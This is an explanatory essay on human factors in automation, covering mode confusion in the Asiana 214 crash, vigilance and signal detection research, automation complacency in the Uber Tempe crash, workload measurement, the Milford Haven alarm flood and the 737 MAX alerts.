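Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude. That altitude was higher than the aircraft's current one, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD the autothrottle does not control airspeed, but he thought it would still keep the aircraft fast enough. None of the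 three pilots in the cockpit, including the instructor beside him, noticed the mode change.

At 500 feet the airspeed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct value for landing, so the airspeed alone looked normal. But the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute when it should have been sinking at about 700. Those two signs should have made the crew abandon the landing. At about 200 feet they noticed that the airspeed was too low, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

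The NTSB attributed the loss of speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation. It listed the crew's handling and monitoring first among the causes, and fatigue and the automation's complexity as contributing factors. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately. Two switches that the instructor used illustrate the complexity. They control the steering guidance on the pilots' displays, but if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed mode again and held 137 knots. This is an example of what Perrow called complex interaction, because few pilots would expect switches for steering guidance to affect speed.

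Boeing argued that the crew had "numerous cues", including the falling airspeed, the wrong thrust setting and the descent below the proper path, as the trade publication AIN reported in *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). Asiana conceded that its pilots had failed to maintain speed and altitude, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), but it also faulted the autothrottle's design. These positions are compatible because the cues were enough for an attentive crew to see that the approach was going wrong, but none directly indicated that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed.

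Inexperience explains only part of the crew's mistake. The pilot flying had 33 hours on the 777, but the instructor had 3,200 and also missed the change. AIN's *Asiana 214*, on the board's June 2014 meeting, reports that other airlines had told board member Robert Sumwalt that their pilots did not understand HOLD well. Investigator Roger Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s. That record suggests that the logic seldom causes accidents, but also that pilots still did not understand it well after three decades of use.

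### Faults hidden by compensation

An operator can know which mode the automation is in and still miss a failure because the automation is compensating for it. In 1985, the autopilot on a Boeing 747 compensated for a failed engine in this way.

Suppose an autopilot can correct a sideways push of up to 20 units, and a fault adds one unit every minute. For 20 minutes the aircraft flies straight, as a healthy aircraft would. In the 21st minute the push exceeds the limit and the autopilot disconnects, so the pilot faces all 21 units at once. If he had been steering by hand, he would have had to press harder every minute and would probably have started looking for the cause much earlier.

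Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can hide a failure in this way until the process can no longer be controlled. She wanted automation to monitor for unusual movements as well as correct them, and to fail obviously. In the example, a pilot who looked at a display of how much correction the autopilot was applying would see the fault within minutes. An alarm set at half the limit would sound after ten minutes, leaving ten more to act.

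Designers still have to choose the threshold. A strong gust can also require a large correction, and pilots will learn to ignore an alarm that sounds in every gust. An alarm that waits until the correction has lasted two minutes would filter out most gusts, but it would sound too late for a fault that reaches the limit in 30 seconds.

### Better training or better feedback

Manufacturers tend to attribute surprises to operators who did not understand the system, while critics of automation blame the machine. Woods and Sarter reject this choice and describe a breakdown in coordination between people and machines. Weak feedback and poor understanding reinforce each other, because a pilot who never notices a mode change cannot learn from it, and one who understands the system poorly has more trouble knowing which indication to look at.

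When researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent, depending on the case. Pilots with more flying time, or more time with automation, did no better. The differences between cases suggest that the complexity of the automation matters more than who is operating it.

Training could still fill specific gaps, such as what HOLD does. Mumaw found that courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but neglected why it behaves as it does and when to use each mode. But airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach the systems. Pilots learned a few basic modes in training and picked up the rest on the job. Airlines under pressure to cut costs tended to use better teaching methods to shorten the course.

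Pilots may also fail to recall their training when they need it. *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (2017) reports a test of 20 airline pilots who had all used predictable exercises to practise recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. They had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. This result is a reason to include unexpected mode changes in simulator training, although the study tested stalls rather than mode errors.

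Better displays have some experimental support, though most of it is indirect. In a simulator study with 20 participants, 12 of them qualified pilots, people spent less time looking at a redesigned mode display and reported a lower workload. This shows the new display was easier to read. To show that it prevents surprises, researchers would have to change the mode without warning, as Johnson and Pritchett did, and count how many pilots notice with each display.

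Simplifying the automation has the strongest case in principle, because nobody has to remember or notice a rule that no longer exists. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB called for both simpler design and better training. Mumaw pointed out that training can reach the pilots of existing aircraft sooner than a new cockpit design can. A redesign can also surprise pilots who learned the old logic. Rushby suggested checking for this by running a pilot's mental model of one aircraft against the actual behaviour of another, so that instructors know which differences to teach.

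## Watching a machine that rarely fails

Even a pilot who knows every rule of the autopilot has to notice when it goes wrong, and on nearly every flight, checking the instruments reveals no fault. People are bad at this kind of watching, perhaps because their attention fades, they stop expecting a fault, or they are looking at something else. Employers need to know the reason, because a rest break can restore attention but won't make anyone expect a fault.

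### The vigilance decrement

At the request of the Royal Air Force, Norman Mackworth ran the first systematic laboratory experiments on keeping watch. His Clock Test, published in 1948, imitated a radar display. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. People watched it for two hours and responded whenever they saw a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

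Bainbridge based her half-hour limit for watching an uneventful display on these results. The limit is a harsh reading of them, since the watchers kept detecting most of the signals. But their accuracy fell so early that replacing them every hour would be too late to prevent the decline. A telephone call partway through the session restored their performance, which suggests that the decline was not simply due to tired eyes.

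In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that perfect vigilance is impossible. If they are right, a system that is safe only when someone catches every rare fault has a design flaw, however good its staff are.

### Why rarer faults lead to more misses

A watcher who misses a fault may have failed to see anything unusual, or may have seen something and decided it was probably nothing. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a fault from normal operation. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one.

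Suppose a healthy gauge reads 100 on average, and its readings follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them between 90 and 110. A fault raises the average to 130 with the same scatter. A reading of 120 could come from either condition, so the operator needs a threshold above which he reports a fault. If a fraction *p* of all readings come from a fault, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is:

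115 + 3.33 × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

The first number is midway between the two averages, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 3.33 is the variance of the readings, 100, divided by the gap of 30 between the averages. The threshold rises as faults become rarer, because a high reading is then more likely to have come from a healthy gauge by chance.

| Readings that come from a fault | Best threshold | Faults missed | False alarms per 10,000 healthy readings |
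|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 122 | 22% | 128 |
| 1 in 100 | 130 | 51% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 138 | 79% | fewer than 1 |

The operator's sensitivity is the same in every row. He misses more faults only because he has sensibly become more reluctant to report them.

This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times worse, the best threshold for a fault that affects one reading in 100 drops to 115, and the operator misses only 7 per cent of faults. But he also raises about seven false alarms for every fault he catches. If his employer complains about false alarms, the operator will raise the threshold again.

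An experimenter has to count false alarms as well as misses to find out whether a watcher's threshold for reporting a fault has changed or his ability to detect one has. If he reports fewer real faults and also raises fewer false alarms, his threshold has probably risen. If he misses more faults while his false alarms stay level or increase, he has become worse at telling faults from normal operation. Raja Parasuraman used this method in 1979 and found that sensitivity fell over time only in tasks that both loaded people's memory and presented events rapidly. Many control rooms are slower than that, so their operators may miss rare faults because their thresholds have risen, which rest would not correct.

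### When a computer does most of the checking

Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, but operators usually have other work. Often a machine also checks for faults first, and the operators have to catch whatever it misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments on this arrangement with 40 people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail an experiment of the same design with 24 people.

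The participants did two tasks by hand. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level. A computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. The computer usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

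For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. Some of them had a computer that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and others had one that caught nine. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. Over the first ten blocks, both halves had to catch the same number of faults themselves, on average.

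In the first block, detection did not differ significantly between participants with constant reliability and those with varying reliability. After the fourth block, the varying-reliability group caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the computer missed, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic checking. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up. Both groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work.

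People in this experiment monitored the computer worse when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Those whose computer missed seven faults in every block monitored it no better than those whose computer missed two, so the experiment doesn't quite show, as is often claimed, that people stop watching a machine that works well. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to something they repeatedly meet in the same form. They suggested that complacency could still limit performance when a computer that had been at least 99 per cent reliable failed completely, but they didn't test one. Even their better computer missed a fault every five minutes, so the results are only indirect evidence about a machine that fails once a year.

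In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Fading attention therefore cannot explain the result by itself. The other tasks must have drawn people away from the gauges.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call this pattern automation complacency, or checking automation less often or less carefully than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence on it and on a related problem, automation bias, in which people give too much weight to a machine's advice. A pharmacist makes a commission error if he dispenses a wrong dose because the software recommended it, and an omission error if he overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no warning.

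Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. An omission error is often a case of complacency, because the pharmacist did not check for himself. Someone can make a commission error even after checking, by discounting evidence against the advice.

The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure complacency. Experts are better at recognizing a fault, but only if they are checking for one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether this was the first failure they had met. Failures affected people more than good experiences did. That is encouraging for training, but people who work with a reliable machine in ordinary service see very few failures to learn from.

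Wrong advice also does more damage than no advice. In another experiment, people diagnosed faults in a simulated process with an aid that was right several times in a row, then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy far more. This supports Bainbridge's recommendation that automation should fail obviously. It is also a reason to worry about people who approve one proposal after another from an AI agent.

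### The sampling objection

In 2000 the researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed faults. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several things to watch has to divide his attention among them, and he should look only occasionally at a source that is nearly always normal. Even if he divides his attention as well as anyone could, he will miss some faults.

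The gauge experiment shows how this can happen. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds could catch them all. That takes 60 glances in ten minutes, and with the more reliable computer there were only two faults to find. Glancing every 30 seconds takes only 20 glances but catches about one fault in three. If each glance makes the tracking a little worse, glancing less often may be the better choice. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the monitoring. Participants still had to catch anything it missed, but rarely looking at the gauges was consistent with the instruction to focus on the other tasks.

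*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested the objection by calculating the best pattern of glances for a simulation of this kind. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. That seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, when growing complacency should have made it worse, so complacency may not have caused their poor detection.

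To test whether people are complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense, experimenters must record how often each person looks at the automated task. They must also calculate beforehand how often a person should look, given how often faults occur, how long they last, how much time a glance takes and how much harm a missed fault does. Only someone who looks less often than that is complacent. A person who looks at a drifting pointer and does nothing has a different problem, and may understand the gauge poorly or need strong evidence before reporting a fault.

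Eye-tracking can help to distinguish complacency from errors in processing information. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, people guided a convoy of three vehicles with advice from a route-planning program. The researchers used eye movements to investigate which of the two explained why people accepted bad advice. Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute. In an experiment with military aviators, neither their general trust in automation nor their trust in the particular system predicted how they used it.

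### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driving itself round a test route in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car with its own experimental software and put one operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses footage from a camera inside the car to reconstruct where the operator was looking.

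While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

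The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Engineers had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency that required very hard braking, in case the alarm was false, and they relied on the operator to act during that second. The operator heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before the crash.

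Moray and Inagaki's defence doesn't work for this operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. On such a road, a five-second glance away is too long, however good the software's record. But her experience would have suggested that such a glance was safe. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

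Investigators called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency may explain why she felt safe looking away, but her situation only loosely resembled the laboratory experiments. Parasuraman's participants missed faults while doing other tasks the experimenters had assigned, whereas the operator was breaking a company rule. Experiments on gauges can't show how many people in her job would do the same.

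Uber's cabin videos gave it better evidence on that question than any laboratory had. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Yet supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos, and the company said it usually spot-checked them only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

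The company had removed two other protections. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could have spotted hazards and would have reminded the driver of her duties. Uber's engineers had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever their software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

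The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls this ranking surprising because investigators had themselves concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The criticism is fair if naming a cause is meant to prevent the next crash, because a new operator in the same car would have faced the same long, uneventful drives with nobody checking on her. But the operator also chose to watch a television show, and most vigilance research concerns people who are trying to pay attention.

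### Manual work, training and gaze alerts

One remedy is to give people the automated task back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using a similar flight simulation over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly did so, and a control group kept the automation throughout. All three groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the computer was monitoring the gauges again.

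The experiment continued for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show how often an operator in a real plant would need a manual period. Switching itself did not seem to do much harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual work. The method suits tasks that people can perform safely by hand, but it would be a poor choice where manual control is much more dangerous than automation, because each manual period would add more risk than better monitoring could remove.

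Training can also include failures, so that people learn from experience that the machine is fallible. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the system failed to raise some alarms for one group, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group checked for themselves more and made fewer omission errors, but they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as before and made just as many commission errors.

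Participants who had seen a failure apparently learned about that specific weakness but did not become more sceptical of the system as a whole. Training should therefore include wrong diagnoses as well as missing alarms, and probably every other important way the system can fail, though this is difficult for failures its designers have not thought of. Warnings alone also have limits, because participants who had only heard about failures checked less than those who had seen them.

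Cameras that monitor the operator's eyes address the problem more directly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor.

The Tempe crash shows roughly how much such an alert could help. The NTSB estimated that the operator had to start braking about two seconds before the impact, and she had looked down four seconds before that deadline. An alert after two seconds of looking down would have left her two seconds to look up, see the woman and start braking. An alert after three seconds would have left her one second, and an alert after four would have left none. A shorter delay would give more time, but alerts would then sound during harmless glances at the mirrors or the tablet.

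Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. A camera would have counted Mumaw's pilots as attentive even when they looked at a mode indication without taking in its meaning. A camera is much better at detecting that someone is watching a television show. In a driving simulator, 34 people used a car that drove itself but sometimes handed back control. Those who trusted the car more looked more often and for longer at the displays inside it. A camera can detect that shift in gaze before anything goes wrong.

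For the same reason, the report to the supervisor might have done more good in Tempe than the alert. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Any reasonable threshold would have flagged that, and her supervisor could have ended the trip. Uber already had the video, but to find those seconds its supervisors would have had to search many hours of uneventful driving, another monitoring task of the kind people do badly.

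## Mental workload and alarm floods

Operators of reliable automation may have too little to do for months, then far too much within a minute of a failure. Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task demands. Researchers measure it to find out whether automation has made a job easier and whether the operator could handle more work.

### Measuring workload

A common questionnaire in aviation and car research is the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales, which researchers often convert to run from 0 to 100. They then compare the scales two at a time and pick the one in each pair that mattered more to their workload. The six scales make 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. These are invented answers from a control-room operator after a plant upset:

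| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance (100 = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The last column adds up to 1,100, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 73. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings. Here that gives only 57, largely because physical demand then counts as much as time pressure, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

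A questionnaire records only the load a person felt. To estimate spare capacity, researchers add a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses to the tone suggest that the main task is using more of the person's capacity, although the second task also interferes a little with the main one.

Equipment can record bodily signs of mental workload continuously, without giving the operator an extra task. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more regular, and the pupils widen under heavy load. But the heart also responds to movement, breathing and speech, and the pupils to light. An operator who runs across a control room shouting instructions will have a fast pulse even if his decisions are easy.

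These measures can give conflicting results for the same drive. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, tested 16 people in a Tesla on about 150 kilometres of Dutch motorway, driving partly by hand and partly with automation they had to supervise. Tesla owners used to the automation felt it reduced their workload, while newcomers felt little difference. Yet the drivers' responses to tones indicated a higher load with the automation on, especially in complex traffic.

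Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate how demanding attentive monitoring is. If so, an employer who only asks operators how busy they feel may give them more to watch than they can handle. The sample was small, though, and the conclusion follows only if a slower response to a tone means the driving took more capacity. The driver may instead have had less capacity to begin with.

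### Whether capacity shrinks when there is little to do

Christopher Wickens proposed in 1981 that people have several mental resources rather than one. Seeing and hearing draw on different resources. So do spatial and verbal thinking, and responding by hand, foot or voice. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resources, so a driver can follow spoken directions more easily than a map. A spoken alarm can likewise reach an operator whose eyes are busy, but deciding what to do about it still requires a general cognitive resource that Wickens proposed all tasks share.

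This theory explains overload better than underload, in which people perform badly because a task demands too little of them. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, argue that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. Suppose a driver has 100 units of capacity and driving by hand takes 60, which leaves 40 for responding to tones. Automation cuts the demand to 30. If capacity stays at 100, the driver has 70 units to spare and should respond faster. If capacity shrinks to 60, the driver has only 30 to spare and should respond more slowly.

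Young and Stanton tested the idea in a driving simulator, using short drives with different amounts of automation. Drivers also did a visual task that they answered by hand, and the researchers divided the number of correct answers by the time drivers spent looking at the task. As automation increased, drivers looked longer for each correct answer. Young and Stanton took this as a sign of reduced capacity, because someone with capacity to spare should not need longer to do the same task. But drivers may instead have looked longer because they had more free time and less need to hurry.

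Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, looked for the effect in brain activity. Twenty people drove a simulator six times for about five minutes each, at various speeds, by hand or with partial automation. A tone sounded every second. One in five tones was high, and the drivers pressed a button when they heard one. Electrodes recorded the P3, a brain response that peaks about a third of a second after a tone. Researchers use it as a sign of how much attention the tone receives.

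With the automation on, drivers rated the task as less demanding, and their P3 response to the tones was smaller. If capacity were fixed, the easier driving should have left more attention for the tones. Mental fatigue also reduced the P3 as the session went on, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between automated and manual driving because the order of the drives was random. The result is consistent with a shrinking capacity, but also with drivers making less effort while their capacity stayed the same, as Solís-Marcos and colleagues acknowledge.

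In *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving, though this doesn't prove the workload was equal. But drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. This suggests that distraction could make drivers slow to intervene even if their capacity doesn't change.

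Other researchers doubt that "capacity" explains much. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review from 2020, argues that mental resources are a metaphor that researchers define in different and sometimes contradictory ways. It also points out that the idea that hard tasks use up people's resources doesn't explain why their minds wander during easy ones. Easy tasks can also be tiring. According to *Mental workload and driving*, a review from 2014, drivers on long, monotonous roads may work hard just to stay awake.

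There is therefore better evidence that automation can reduce attention within minutes than there is for the cause. The cause matters to an employer because a worker making less effort might respond to encouragement, while one with reduced capacity would need a more demanding job. None of these experiments measured how fast reduced capacity recovers, which would be even more useful to know for an operator facing a sudden failure.

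### Why average workload is misleading

Automation can also reduce work when people have little to do and add to it when they are busiest, a pattern Earl Wiener called "clumsy automation". In field studies of airline crews, he found that flight computers reduced pilots' work while cruising and could add to it near airports. For example, if a controller assigns a different runway during the descent, a pilot may have to type a new route into the computer when he should be looking out for other aircraft.

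Averaging workload over a shift hides that pattern. Suppose a control-room operator works a 12-hour shift. For 700 minutes, the plant takes up 15 per cent of his time, or 105 minutes. In the other 20 minutes, a fault creates enough work for two and a half people, or 50 minutes of work. The total is 155 minutes of work in a 720-minute shift, so his average workload is less than 22 per cent. The work created by the fault can't be postponed, so he needs another one and a half people for those 20 minutes. A manager who saw only the average might give him a second plant to watch.

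Published averages can also hide cases of high workload. A review of 32 studies, mostly in simulators, found that drivers rated their workload 21 per cent lower on average with automation. But Stapel and colleagues report that in one road test of a prototype, drivers rated their workload at 42 per cent with the automation on and 27 per cent when driving by hand. They were new to the car, had to perform several manoeuvres and answer an interviewer, and reported problems with how the automation behaved. These conditions resemble an operator's during a failure more closely than a quiet simulated motorway does.

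An employer deciding how many people a process needs when it fails should measure the workload during the busiest few minutes of past failures. This should include work left undone, because an operator who ignores half his alarms may look no busier than one who receives half as many.

### The Milford Haven alarm flood

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire. Staff kept one unit running, which broke heavy oil down into lighter products. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the unit's vessels was stuck shut, although the control system indicated that it was open. The operators kept feeding liquid into the vessel. The excess escaped into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and overfilled a drum meant to catch small amounts of liquid. At 1:23 PM a pipe leading from the drum broke.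 About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries.

According to the investigation report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK safety regulator, there were 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to deal with them. If an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm, work out which part of the plant it concerns and decide whether it matters, 275 alarms take about 46 minutes. The two men had 22 minutes between them, even if they did nothing else. An operator in that position can silence most alarms without reading them, or stop looking at the list and rely on his other displays.

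The other displays were not much help. HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, criticises control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. An alarm reports one measurement, such as a high level in one vessel. To find the stuck valve, the operators needed to compare the flow of liquid into the vessel with the flow out, and separate alarms could not show that comparison, however many there were.

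Industry has since published benchmarks for alarm rates. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their main figures are for each operator over ten minutes:

| Alarms in ten minutes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | Very likely acceptable in normal operation (both documents) |
| 2 | The most an operator can manage as a long-term average (ISA-18.2) |
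| Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable just after a major upset (EEMUA 191) |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood (ISA-18.2) |
| More than 100 | Excessive after an upset, and likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system (EEMUA 191) |
| About 125 | Milford Haven, if the two operators divided the alarms evenly |

Hours after the first disturbance, the Milford Haven operators were therefore receiving alarms at more than 12 times the rate that counts as a flood. The benchmarks are rules of thumb, and a low count doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. Nine alarms in ten minutes may be easy to handle if each only requires closing a valve, but far too many if each needs a separate diagnosis.

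The explosion also had causes other than the alarms. The HSE summary lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. More than four hours passed between the storm and the explosion. A rule requiring a shutdown once the operators could no longer explain what the plant was doing might have prevented the explosion without anyone sorting through the alarms.

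### Deciding whether to switch attention

Operators have to decide which alarms deserve their attention, and a count of alarms doesn't reflect this. David Woods pointed out that busy operators cannot tell whether an alarm is worth an interruption until they have looked at it, and by then they have already interrupted their work. He argued that a good alarm therefore conveys enough about its importance for operators to judge it without turning away from their current task.

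In operating theatres, for example, a monitor beeps with every heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen in the patient's blood falls. An anaesthetist inserting a breathing tube can hear whether the oxygen is steady, drifting or dropping fast, and can decide whether to stop. A buzzer that sounded the same for a loose sensor and a dying patient would force her to look up every time.

A fixed order of priority solves only part of the problem, because an alarm's importance depends on what else is happening. A low-flow alarm on a pump is urgent when the pump should be running but meaningless when someone has switched it off for maintenance. Designers who assign each alarm a priority in advance have to guess what the operator will be doing when it sounds.

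### Simultaneous alerts on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers made such a guess about the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To prevent it from moving the stabilizer again, they had to use two other switches to cut off power to the stabilizer's motor.

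The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabilizer's movement, correct it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It assessed the danger with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, so they saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Partly because of its assumptions about pilots, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

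The simulator tests left out the sensor failure that would make MCAS act. That failure also sets off other alerts. The stick shaker vibrates a pilot's control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and messages indicate that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the real event therefore had to consider several possible problems, each of which might call for a different checklist.

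Crews met this combination on three flights, and each crew responded differently. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain cut off the power, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew kept correcting the nose by hand. MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the last few corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut off the power soon after MCAS's second push, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and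 157 people died.

US rules already required alerts to be understandable when several appear at once. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and its guidance did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of these alerts on pilots when making its assumptions. It asked the FAA to require an assessment of this effect for the MAX and other airliners, to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that make the most urgent action clear.

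The report is strong evidence that Boeing's test was incomplete, but weaker evidence about how much the alerts contributed to the crashes. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the agency's announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The first Lion Air crew survived with the same kinds of alerts, and the Ethiopian crew seem to have found the right switches quickly but still crashed. To measure the alerts' effect, an experimenter could give some crews only the stabilizer movement and others the complete sensor failure, and compare how long each group took to cut off power to the stabilizer.

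### Reducing alarms without hiding the one that matters

On the MAX, a single faulty sensor set off the stick shaker and both messages. Many alarm floods also start with a single fault. If a pump stops, the flow falls, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each drop sets off an alarm. Software with a model of how the equipment connects can show the stopped pump at the top of the list and the other alarms beneath it.

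Engineers can also make simpler improvements, such as deleting alarms that require no action and stopping an alarm from repeating when a measurement hovers around its limit. If a tank's alarm sounds at 80 per cent full and clears at 79.9, ripples on the surface may set it off dozens of times an hour. Setting the alarm to clear only at 75 per cent means the same ripples set it off once.

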